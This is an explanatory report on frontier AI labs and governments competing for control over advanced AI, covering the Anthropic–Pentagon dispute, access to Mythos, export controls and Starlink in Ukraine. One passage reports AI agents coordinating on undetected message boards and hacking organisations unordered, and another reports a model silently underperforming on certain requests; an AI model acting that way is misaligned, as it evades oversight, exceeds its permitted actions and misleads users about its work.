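# Frontier AI labs and national governments as rival centres of power over transformative AI

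## Labs, governments and what each can control

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write software, analyse documents, hold a conversation and work through long tasks. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of their leaders expect these models to develop into transformative AI, which would change economies and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Governments normally regard decisions with such large consequences as theirs to make, but private companies have so far made most of the decisions about AI. In 2026 the United States government and several European governments began to contest some of them openly.

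Calling labs and governments rival centres of power is partly a factual claim about what a company can do when a government wants something else. It often also implies a judgment about who ought to decide. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about that judgment, and not all heads of labs defend private control. According to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called in early 2026 for a debate on whether elected governments or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, and said it might be better if a government built human-level AI.

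### Why companies build the leading models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a vast body of text and other data. They found that performance improves fairly predictably as they add data, computing power and model size, a regularity they call a scaling law. This made AI research more like heavy industry, because building a leading model requires halls full of specialised chips, the electricity to run them and staff who know how to use them.

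*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. Companies' share of the computing power in this dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The leading machine in January 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand equal to that of 250,000 households.

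Public machines also kept growing, but more slowly. Pilz and colleagues estimate that performance grew 2.7 times a year for leading company systems and 1.9 times a year for public ones, a difference that compounds to roughly eightfold over six years. Their data rely on what owners disclose and cover only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a secret government machine would not appear in them. Pilz and colleagues still consider the overall distribution broadly representative.

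Spending shows a similar imbalance. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the federal one excludes military research and some private investment pays for things other than research, but a gap of more than thirty to one is probably too wide for those differences to explain. Segal also points out that this imbalance is unusual, since public money drove the discoveries in nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet that American power came to depend on.

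Any large country could afford a $7 billion machine, so cost alone does not explain why states left the field to companies. Companies had a stronger reason to buy one because they could sell what it produced, and they bought many more to serve a fast-growing number of users. Governments and universities had mostly wanted such machines for science. Entering later may be harder. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trends up to 2025 continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply. Few governments could match that even if they tried.

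This best describes the United States, which hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the dataset. China was second with 15%. Chinese companies also build their country's models, but Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command, setting the strategy and steering private effort towards it. The rivalry between labs and the state is therefore mainly American, though it affects every country that relies on American models.

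### Four kinds of control

Control of an AI model can mean any of four things, and different organisations can hold each kind at the same time.

| Kind of control | What it settles | How a lab exercises it | How a government can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who holds the model, the equipment and the profits | Shares, trade secrets | Buying or seizing shares or assets |
| Direction of development | What developers build, how fast and with which safeguards | Research budgets, hiring | Funding, licensing, orders to produce |
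| Access | Which people, companies and countries can run the model | Accounts, lists of partners | Export controls |
| Use | What those with access may do with it | Terms of service, refusals trained into the model | Criminal law, contract terms |

Leading American AI labs have more control over access to their products than most sellers do, because their customers usually never receive a copy of the model. Someone who buys a tractor or a rifle keeps it after a dispute with the seller, but an AI model stays on servers run by the lab or a cloud company. Users send it requests over the internet, and the operator can close an account at any time.

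A lab and a government can control different aspects of the same model, as happened in June 2026. The US government issued an export control directive, an order that forbids supplying a product to foreign persons or countries, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. The company still owned the models and decided what to build next, but the government now decided who could run them. The government's control was incomplete. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept an older preview version.

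This division of control can also be reversed. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon earlier that year, the military had access to the company's models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal strikes. The Strategist summarises the Pentagon's position as "You make it, and we'll decide how to use it". Government officials need little technical knowledge to switch a model off, but they would need a great deal to decide what a lab should build.

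### What makes an organisation a centre of power

In this report, a centre of power is an organisation that can make decisions of public consequence and hold to them against a government's wishes. A supermarket chain can arrange its shelves as it likes whatever a minister thinks, but it is not a centre of power because little of public importance depends on the result. Nor is a state hospital, which makes decisions on which lives depend but must give way when the health ministry orders otherwise.

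In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), the German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic definition of the state as the human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Private persons and companies may use force only as far as the state permits. By this definition, no lab comes close to being a state. It has no police, courts or territory, and its staff will let in officers who have a warrant. Weber's definition helps explain why a government would win a final confrontation with a lab if it were willing to have one, but it is less useful for understanding the long periods when the government does not use force.

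In *States and Markets* (1988), Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, distinguished relational power, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which others must make their choices. She located structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge. A lab exercises structural power when it decides which requests its model will refuse or which banks may test it first, because it changes what others can do without threatening them or giving them orders. Strange did not limit this kind of power to states, and in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) she argued that much authority had already passed from governments to markets and large firms.

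Segal suggests that AI companies could set technical and safety standards before regulators do, or cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models during a dispute over taxes or content moderation. He gives no example of a lab that has cut off a state in such a dispute.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the boldest claim in 2021, when he announced a "technopolar moment", by analogy with the unipolar and bipolar orders of earlier decades. In a later *Foreign Affairs* essay, excerpted in The Living Library, he explains the term as an emerging order in which a few large technology companies rival states for geopolitical influence and exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space and, increasingly, the physical world. The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?* answered the original essay with "Not really". Weber's definition gives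 one good reason for that answer, and Bremmer himself had written that the companies' power to act was limited.

In 2021 Bremmer saw three possible futures: companies displace states in the digital sphere, states reassert themselves in a fragmented one, or technology firms lead a new order as state dominance fades. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he described a mixture instead. In China the state directs the companies. In the United States he saw some technology leaders capturing public power instead of escaping it, and he feared a "fusion" of government and technology companies more than a contest between them. He was writing while Musk held wide authority in the Trump administration. The events of 2026 fit that account less well, because the same administration designated Anthropic a security risk to military supply and then restricted its exports, so a government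 can evidently fuse with one company while in conflict with another.

### What each side holds

The labs hold the trained models, which are large files stored on guarded machines. They employ the researchers who know how to make the next ones. They also own or rent much of the world's AI computing power, and investors have so far kept funding more. Governments make laws and enforce them, with armed officers as a last resort. They control borders, including exports and visas for foreign engineers. They also grant the licences and permits needed to build a data centre or connect it to the grid, and they are very large customers.

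A lab's offices, servers and staff all sit in some state's territory, where a court order can reach them, so a government can stop a lab quickly, but it cannot easily replace one. Segal notes that insight into the models' strengths and weaknesses is mostly held by the labs, so governments may learn late of a breakthrough or a flaw. An official who wants to know how dangerous a new model is must either trust its maker or get access to the model, which the maker can refuse unless a law requires it.

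### Lobbies, arms contractors and systems that escape control

A lab acts as a separate centre of power only where it makes the consequential decision itself, for instance by withholding a model that ministers want. When labs lobby, they are trying to influence government as other large companies always have, and even if they succeed in changing a law, the legislature still makes the decision. The nearly $300 million that Musk spent, by Bremmer's figure, to help Donald Trump win the 2024 election is also influence of this kind, since it bears on who runs the state and how.

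An arms contractor decides more than a lobby does, but usually within limits set by a government ministry. A maker of fighter aircraft builds to a military specification, sells to a few governments and needs a licence for each foreign sale. It does not normally tell an air force which lawful missions to fly. A frontier lab, by contrast, designs its models for a general market of companies and individuals. The military is one customer among many, buying an existing product that comes with the lab's own rules of use.

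Both comparisons assume that people decide what AI systems do. But an AI system might also act against the intentions of everyone responsible for it, and this happened on a small scale in 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) mentions two cases. That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had coordinated on message boards that nobody had detected and then hacked the research platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations. Nobody at either company is said to have ordered these attacks. The labs lost control of their systems, whereas a rivalry with government presupposes that they have it. Loss of control also affects that rivalry, because each incident gives officials a reason to step in.

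### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company used the model to find thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anyone who finds such a flaw can fix it or exploit it, so Anthropic restricted the model to organisations that would use it for defence. It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free usage.

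Some observers have accused the company of exaggerating what its product can do. If they are right, the selection mattered less than it seemed. The best outside evidence is a test by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute found Mythos to be a significant leap over earlier models but could not say with certainty whether it could break into well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

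One strange omission in the United States was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants and banks from attack. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence service under the Pentagon, was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Two days later, another Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA lacked access and that other officials were still negotiating for civilian agencies. It did not establish whether turmoil inside CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, had slowed the agency's efforts to secure access.

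European governments had even less access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Decoder cites a Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies, in which only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic. The German agency had not been able to test the model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI research, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. In Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, also raises a commercial concern, asking for all relevant institutions to get access to avoid "competitive distortions".

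Euro area finance ministers discussed access to Mythos in May. The Star's *Euro finance chiefs want Mythos access to prepare defences* (2026) quotes Spain's economy minister, Carlos Cuerpo, on the need to "ensure our companies have access to these models". The Star's *EU in talks with Anthropic to get banks tested for Mythos flaws* (2026) reports that he privately proposed that Europe consider legal instruments such as the EU's AI Act to help guarantee that access.

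Anthropic wanted to give some 70 more organisations access to its Mythos model, for a total of around 120. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House opposed this on security grounds and that officials also feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replies that "Compute is not a constraint" and describes the talks with the government as collaborative.

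On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme by more than it had proposed in the plan the White House opposed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announces about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government. This wording suggests that the government had agreed to the expansion. The export directive followed within three weeks and also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

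The episode is mixed evidence on whether Anthropic meets the definition of a centre of power. Anthropic made a decision of public consequence and held to it from April until late May, when it offered ENISA access, while European ministers, central bankers and security agencies asked for something else. The delay after that is harder to attribute. Business Standard describes months of wrangling over the scope of ENISA's access, which the American restrictions then complicated. The European Commission's legal enforcement powers were due to begin in August, and its spokesman, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, said it would then secure access "if needed". ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement". ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. According to a person familiar with the matter, the British institute did not get it either.

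Anthropic has not shown comparable independence from the American government. It negotiated over the expansion and complied with the directive. Foreign officials seem to have understood this early. In April Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged European governments to approach "the company — or rather the United States" (Canepa, 2026, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). But Anthropic still sets the rules for access within Washington's limits. On 6 October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models, for which security teams may apply.

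### Starlink over Ukraine

The other hard case is Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. When Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022, SpaceX sent terminals within days and helped keep Ukraine's government and army connected. Bremmer treats this help, and Musk's later refusal to extend coverage to Crimea, as examples of technopolar power, with an unelected businessman altering the course of a war. Reuters has reported a separate episode around Kherson in September 2022, which Bremmer's essay does not mention.

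Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink coverage switched off in Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, to stop a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected himself, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had refused their request to enable it (Snopes, 2023). Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Days later he gave another reason, that US sanctions forbade service in Russian-occupied territory without special permission. If the sanctions were decisive, Crimea shows a company obeying its own government. Bremmer says that even the Pentagon could not change Musk's mind, which would make Crimea a much stronger case of private power but is hard to reconcile with the sanctions explanation.

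Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk told a senior engineer to cut existing Starlink coverage in Kherson, a region that Ukrainian troops were trying to retake (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). The report cites three people familiar with the command. *Musk switched off Starlink during Ukrainian counteroffensive in Kherson Oblast in 2022* (Mishchenko, 2025) relays the finding that the shutdown seriously disrupted communications at the front. Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon and got few explanations, according to the reprint in The Asian Age (2025).

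If the report is accurate, Kherson is the clearer example, because Musk withdrew a service that an army in combat was relying on, and nobody has cited a sanctions rule as the reason. He acted against the evident wishes of the Ukrainian government, but it is unknown whether he also acted against those of the US government. Reuters could not determine whether the White House or the Pentagon discussed the outage with him afterwards, and the Defense Department declined to comment. As with Mythos, the evidence of a company's independence is better when the objecting government is foreign and its courts and police cannot reach the company's headquarters.

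An agreement has since given Kyiv some of what it wanted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), SpaceX and the Ukrainian authorities settled on a way in February 2026 to stop Russian troops from using Starlink without authorisation. SpaceX began deactivating terminals in Ukraine that were not registered on one of two Ukrainian platforms. It also began shutting down any that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, so that Russian forces could not mount them on attack drones. Ukrainian officials now help decide who gets a connection, but SpaceX still turns connections on and off.

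## The argument that a state cannot leave this power in private hands

Ukraine had to bargain with SpaceX because it could not compel an American company. The United States government can compel American labs, and some commentators argue that it will eventually use that power against any lab that claims final authority over its own models. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made this argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* in March 2026, days after Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses of Anthropic's models, but Anthropic would not drop its exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by announcing a supply-chain risk designation, which bars a supplier from some or all defence contracts on security grounds.

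### Thompson's premises

Thompson starts from the view that international law is a fiction because no body has the power to enforce it, so force decides disputes between states. In The a16z Show's *Ben Thompson* (2026), an interview about the essay, he applies the same point within countries. People pay taxes because the law requires it, he says, but people with guns enforce that law and will come for anyone who refuses.

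In January, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson takes the comparison literally. When he wrote, the United States had just bombed Iran, which was still pursuing nuclear weapons, but it could not do the same to North Korea, which already had them. If AI is similarly important, he reasons, the government has an interest in everything a lab does, not just the terms on which it sells to the military.

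1. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, change what a state is free to do.
2. AI is such a capability or will become one.
3. Whoever has the final say over the use of such a capability holds a power base that could rival the military.
4. A state will not tolerate a power base of that kind that claims independence from it.
5. No stable arrangement exists between obedience and independence.

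On this argument, a lab must submit to the state or the state will break it. In Thompson's version, Anthropic must accept a "subservient position" and leave decisions about how its AI is used to Congress and the president, or the government will either destroy the company or remove Amodei.

The numbering is not Thompson's, and his only support for the fifth premise is to call the choice "quite binary". The premise needs stating because the other four show only that the government will act, not how. The argument is also conditional. Thompson grants that current models obviously do not rival the US military, and asks what follows if they are on course to do so, as Amodei has long maintained. Someone who thinks AI will remain a useful but ordinary technology can accept every other premise and still reject the conclusion.

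### Smith and the monopoly on force

Noah Smith, an economics writer who counts Amodei as a friend, makes this argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He bases it on the monopoly on force, which Weber considered the mark of a state. If a private militia could defeat the army, Smith argues, the state could no longer make laws or protect anyone. He sees the same principle in American gun law, under which a citizen may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun, let alone a nuclear bomb. The owner of a single nuclear bomb could destroy a city and nobody could prevent it, even though one bomb would not defeat the US military.

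Smith adds that many people who build AI expect it to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. In his view, a company that demands full control over such a system is asking to own nuclear weapons. In the extreme case, a lab would build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, and keep it obedient. Whoever commanded that lab would effectively rule the world, and if several labs did this, their leaders would become warlords. Smith argues that no government of any kind would knowingly permit this, and concludes that the labs can only try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it.

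Weber asked who may rightfully use force, whereas Smith asks who could win a fight. A private security firm passes Weber's test as long as the state licenses it, but under Smith's test a licence makes no difference if the firm could defeat the army. This complicates Smith's recommendation that labs submit. If merely possessing a system that powerful threatens the state, a lab that signs every contract and obeys every order still threatens it, and the state would have to take the system away. Thompson asks for less, since a lab that left decisions about use to elected officials could keep its models. Submission could therefore mean anything from accepting one contract term to handing over the company's main asset.

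### A prediction that reads like advice

Thompson says in the interview that he did not write a "normative article", and he regrets leaving out a caveat saying so. He used "intolerable" to mean intolerable to those with power. He says the supply-chain designation is probably too broad, shares Anthropic's worry about surveillance and would like Congress to legislate on it.

The caveat would have helped, because the essay also contains Thompson's preferences. He writes that he would rather elected officials held this power than Amodei, and he ends by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality. Stratechery's weekly summary, *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, describes the company's concerns as legitimate and its position as intolerable, without specifying to whom. A post on the blog Birchtree interprets the essay as support for the government, and contrasts it with what it describes as Thompson's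 outrage when Biden administration staff merely pointed Twitter to posts that might break its rules.

A forecast like this is useful whatever its author thinks of the government. Warning someone that a mugger is armed gives them a reason to hand over their wallet, but does not imply that the mugger has a right to it. Similarly, Thompson's argument from force can persuade a lab that resistance is dangerous without establishing that the government ought to win. That would take a moral argument, such as the one from democratic accountability that Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, made during the dispute. Thompson quotes Luckey with approval but describes his own argument as "more basic and brutal".

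Smith marks the difference more clearly, presenting the lack of a third option as a fact and submission as his personal recommendation. But he blurs it when he writes that nobody can reasonably "expect" a nation-state to let private rulers emerge, because "expect" can mean either to predict something or to fairly demand it. A reader can agree that governments will probably try to seize such systems and still demand that they act lawfully, or not at all.

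### How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who has interviewed Amodei, answered Thompson in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI, like industrialisation, has thousands of uses across the economy. By Thompson's logic, governments during the Industrial Revolution could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Industry did produce terrible weapons, including chemical weapons and eventually the atomic bomb, but free societies restricted those weapons without taking control of industry as a whole. Patel wants them to treat AI the same way, by banning particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and passing laws against abuse by the government.

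The industrial comparison supports Thompson's argument more than Patel allows. Patel mentions the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. He describes it as a way to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. The United States thus left its factories in private hands but kept a reserve power over their output. But this power is much narrower than a right to destroy a company that refuses, so the history does not support the harsher half of Thompson's choice.

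In June, after the export directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that critics who thought Mythos too weak to justify the order had missed the point, since the next model or the one after would be powerful enough. The blurb for another of his June pieces, on Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War* page, calls the administration "very likely wrong about Fable". These two judgments are compatible, but together they make the second premise very hard to test. A weak model is not evidence against a claim about a later one. And if officials act on a mistaken estimate of a model, their action is evidence only of what they feared it could do.

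Anthropic is in a weak position to make this objection because it has argued for years that AI is exceptionally dangerous. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) notes the irony that the government now uses the same reasoning against the company.

In the interview, Thompson himself mentions two ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Governments can track and intercept fissile material, whereas a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are software. The other difference is the source of funding. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, decided early on to sell chips to the government but not to design them for it, because he foresaw that the much larger consumer and business market would fund faster progress than government orders could. Thompson says AI developers depend on that market even more. He puts the industry's capital spending at close to a trillion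 dollars a year, compared with government contracts in the single-digit billions.

A government that broke a leading lab would therefore damage the commercial business that pays for the next model. Patel also expects the Pentagon's leverage over the wider industry to shrink. Once AI is part of every product, he argues, most technology companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and the Pentagon would drop the Pentagon, because its contracts are a tiny fraction of their revenue. Thompson replies that the government is a small customer but has guns. He is right that a large market does not protect a lab from coercion, but force cannot make commercial customers keep paying for the lab's product, which gives a government a reason to prefer milder methods.

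### One supplier or several

Patel's main objection to the nuclear comparison is that Thompson imagines a private company that alone can build the bomb, whereas Anthropic has about half a dozen competitors by Patel's count. Patel argues that a government that can sign a voluntary contract with one of them has a weak case for overriding another company's property rights. OpenAI provided an example on the day Hegseth announced the designation, when it said it had agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work.

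Patel agrees that it would be unacceptable for a company to be private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use its lead to take over the world. He identifies this scenario as the crux of his disagreement with people like Thompson. He expects many competitive companies at every layer of the supply chain, and thinks that a wide range of developers will always be able to match the leading models within 12 months.

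Smith's warlord argument answers this, though he does not address it to Patel. If several labs each held a superintelligence, the government would be weaker than each of them, and competition among them would not restore its authority. Patel and Smith are worried about different dangers. Competition protects a government from depending on one supplier, which was the Pentagon's complaint in 2026, but it does little to protect a government from private companies that have each become stronger than the state, if that ever happens. Patel's prediction of rapid catching-up is also relevant to that danger, because it implies that governments would soon have comparable systems of their own.

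### Refusing a use and commanding an army

Anthropic refused to allow two uses of its product, but it did not try to direct soldiers, choose targets or stop the Pentagon from doing the same work with other tools. A state can keep Weber's monopoly by forbidding private violence, without obliging every business to supply it with the means of violence. The US government can also put pressure on a lab without using force. Patel points out that it can withhold permits, bring antitrust cases or use its contracts with the companies that supply the lab's chips.

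Patel concedes that no military can give a private company a kill switch on technology its operations rely on, even under a condition that sounds reasonable. His example is Elon Musk selling Starlink to a future Democratic administration and reserving the right to cut it off if he judges that the military is fighting a war Congress has not authorised. In Hegseth's place, Patel would probably have declined the contract with Anthropic. He also expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce, including soldiers, within 20 years. A supplier that could withdraw its AI from such an army would come close to commanding it, even if it had asked only for a veto.

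Luckey also argues, in the post that Thompson quotes, that words such as "autonomous" and "defensive" have no fixed meaning, so whoever applies them to a particular operation has a share in running it. This is true, but laws need interpreting as well. Patel recalls that the National Security Agency gathered the phone records of practically everyone in America under a power to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. A contract for all lawful uses therefore leaves the hard cases to the government's own lawyers.

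The June essay offers different evidence. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced that the model would perform worse, without telling the user, on requests to help develop rival frontier models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It soon changed the policy, and Fable now passes such requests to an older model and tells the user. Thompson argues that Anthropic showed it was able and willing to alter its models silently for policy ends, which confirmed some of its critics' worst fears about supply-chain risk. His case is weaker than he suggests, because the company published the policy in advance and did not aim it at the military. The episode does show that a lab can limit what a customer achieves without openly refusing a request.

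### Which part of the state objects

The American government has courts, a Congress and many agencies that often disagree, but the fourth premise assumes that the state has one will. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, objects in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that defenders of the designation speak of the United States government when in effect they mean the executive branch. Even the Pentagon is not fully unified. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, calls it a labyrinthine bureaucracy with complex interests of its own.

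In the dispute with Anthropic, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but Thompson notes that the law appears to give him authority only over work done under government contracts. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the formal letter then used a narrow form of the designation that would not disrupt the company much. The Pentagon's own NSA used Mythos regardless. Both the Biden and the Trump administrations had earlier agreed to the same restrictions that Hegseth found unacceptable, so the government can evidently tolerate them for a while.

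Thompson would probably answer that these are details. He insists in the interview that he is describing any politician, not only Donald Trump, and that legal rights last only while those who can use force respect them. But in a country where officials usually obey court orders, the law determines whose instructions the people with guns will follow. If the executive branch wants to break a lab, a judge or a new president may stop it. Control of state power also changes hands. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*, Farrell suggests that the precedent could end up hurting Musk and Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, since arbitrary state power can be used against many targets. The premise holds best when all parts of the government agree about the threat, as they might after a catastrophe. It is much weaker in a quarrel over contract terms.

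### Buying from someone else

Dean Ball (2026) made the best-known case against the forced choice in *Clawed*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional at the start of March. According to EconTalk (2026), he had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan. In the passages that Noahpinion reproduces, Ball accepts the government's principle. Anthropic's restrictions looked to him more like policy than technical limits, and he thinks the military should probably not agree to such terms and private firms should not try to set them.

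Ball objects to the remedy. The Pentagon could have cancelled the contract and explained publicly that it would not accept policy limits from suppliers. Instead, it threatened a penalty that Ball describes as reserved for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Every investor would understand the message as "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Ball regards this as an attack on private property. Gizmodo quotes him as seeing "only downsides" to the designation when far less harmful alternatives were available. Zvi Mowshowitz likewise argues that the Pentagon had many less restrictive ways to secure a reliable supply, if that was its concern.

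Thompson comes close to Ball's position in his own essay, where he remarks that replacing Anthropic with another supplier in the Pentagon's systems could be seen as a proper end to the stand-off. He does not stop there because he thinks a change of supplier leaves the independent power base intact. In the interview he says he thinks the designation was meant to hurt Anthropic, since a government that feels threatened will not let a company that refuses to be subservient build up power, though he does not endorse this.

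If this reading of the motive is correct, Ball's advice was sound but did not address what officials wanted, because they were not mainly trying to buy software. Outsiders would find this hard to check. Smith suggests a simpler motive, that the administration saw Anthropic as "woke" and treated the matter partly as a culture war. Either motive would have led to the same designation.

Ball also describes a middle way that does not depend on the choice of supplier. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a machine-written summary of an interview, he proposes that the government supervise frontier labs much as it supervises banks. Officials would oversee each company as a whole instead of approving each product, and the company would stay private. In an emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power. He opposes state ownership,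 which he thinks would damage international trust and could end in tyranny. Smith complains that the public has powerful AI agents without licensing or monitoring. Licences and inspections would presumably leave the companies in business, so the regulation he calls for in his title looks much like the third option he rules out.

### Why only one lab

If AI threatens the state because of its capabilities, then every leading lab is a threat. Yet the government acted against one company and signed a contract with its closest rival on the same day. Google stayed out of the dispute. Nobody in the administration appears to have proposed that OpenAI or Google give up its independence.

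Thompson's essay contains a reply, because his fourth premise covers only a power structure that is "expressly seeking to assert independence". On this reading, officials punished defiance, and companies that did not defy them had nothing to fear. This explains the choice of target, but it changes the argument, since the danger now comes from a company's public attitude towards the government rather than from the technology. OpenAI's arrangement makes it even harder to separate defiant companies from compliant ones. As Thompson understands it, OpenAI accepted lawful use as the limit but kept the freedom to stop its models from carrying out surveillance, which he compares to a contest with the government over who can outwit the safeguards. If so, OpenAI kept much of what Anthropic had asked for without claiming it as a right.

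Smith's version explains less well why the government singled out Anthropic, because it depends on capability alone. Taken at face value, it predicts that the government will eventually move against all the leading labs, including the obedient ones. Ross Douthat's column in the Oman Observer, *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict*, takes that longer view and treats the fight over Anthropic's models as an early stage in a struggle between private powers and governments over who rules a world dominated by AI. So far, the evidence fits narrower explanations about equally well, including party politics and a clash of personalities.

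### Researchers who leave governments out

Thompson's prediction, if correct, also undermines a plan that many people who work on AI seem to share. They picture a contest among companies in which governments play little part. Some of them join the lab they consider most responsible, to help it win or to have influence at the decisive moment. But even if one lab built a safe superintelligence, a careless rival could release a dangerous one a month later. The winner would have to stop everyone else on Earth from doing so, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act. That would require control over every government, and it is not clear why governments would allow it.

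A defender of the plan can answer that a lab does not need to overpower governments if it can persuade them. Anthropic has asked for extensive regulation, and Patel quotes its safety roadmap as suggesting that the most advanced systems may need rules closer to those for nuclear energy or finance. A lab that relies on such rules to restrain its rivals has a workable plan, but it has also accepted that the government will restrain it too, which is close to the submission Thompson recommends.

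Others may doubt that a pivotal act is necessary. Thompson himself believes the best defence against AI will be more AI, widely distributed, and Patel's world of many competing companies supports the same view. In such a world no single lab wins, so none has to disarm the rest. Officials might also notice too late, because capabilities could grow faster than a government can respond. The June directive is a reason not to rely on this, since officials took two models offline long before anyone claimed that a lab had built a superintelligence.

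Some people in the field have taken the state into account. Patel quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that it was "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. Thompson calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, the one person honest about where the argument leads, because he had written in *Time* about the possible bombing of data centres.

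### Which premises carry the conclusion

Few people would dispute that nuclear weapons change what a state can do, and the forecast about AI mainly affects when the argument starts to apply. The conclusion depends more on the claim that a government will treat independent control over powerful AI as a threat to itself, and most on the claim that it will destroy a company that does not fully obey. The evidence from 2026 gives some support to the first claim and little to the second. Seven months after Thompson wrote, Anthropic had made concessions to Washington over access to its models but kept some say of its own, and the government had neither destroyed the company nor removed Amodei. Thompson could fairly say that AI has not yet reached the level at which he expects the choice to become unavoidable.

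If AI never becomes comparable to nuclear weapons, the dispute is about ordinary procurement, and either side may refuse the deal. If AI becomes that powerful but many suppliers continue to offer it, the government has good reason to avoid relying on any one of them, but not to ruin one that refuses. If the executive cannot count on Congress and the courts, a lab should expect pressure, with results that depend on judges and elections.

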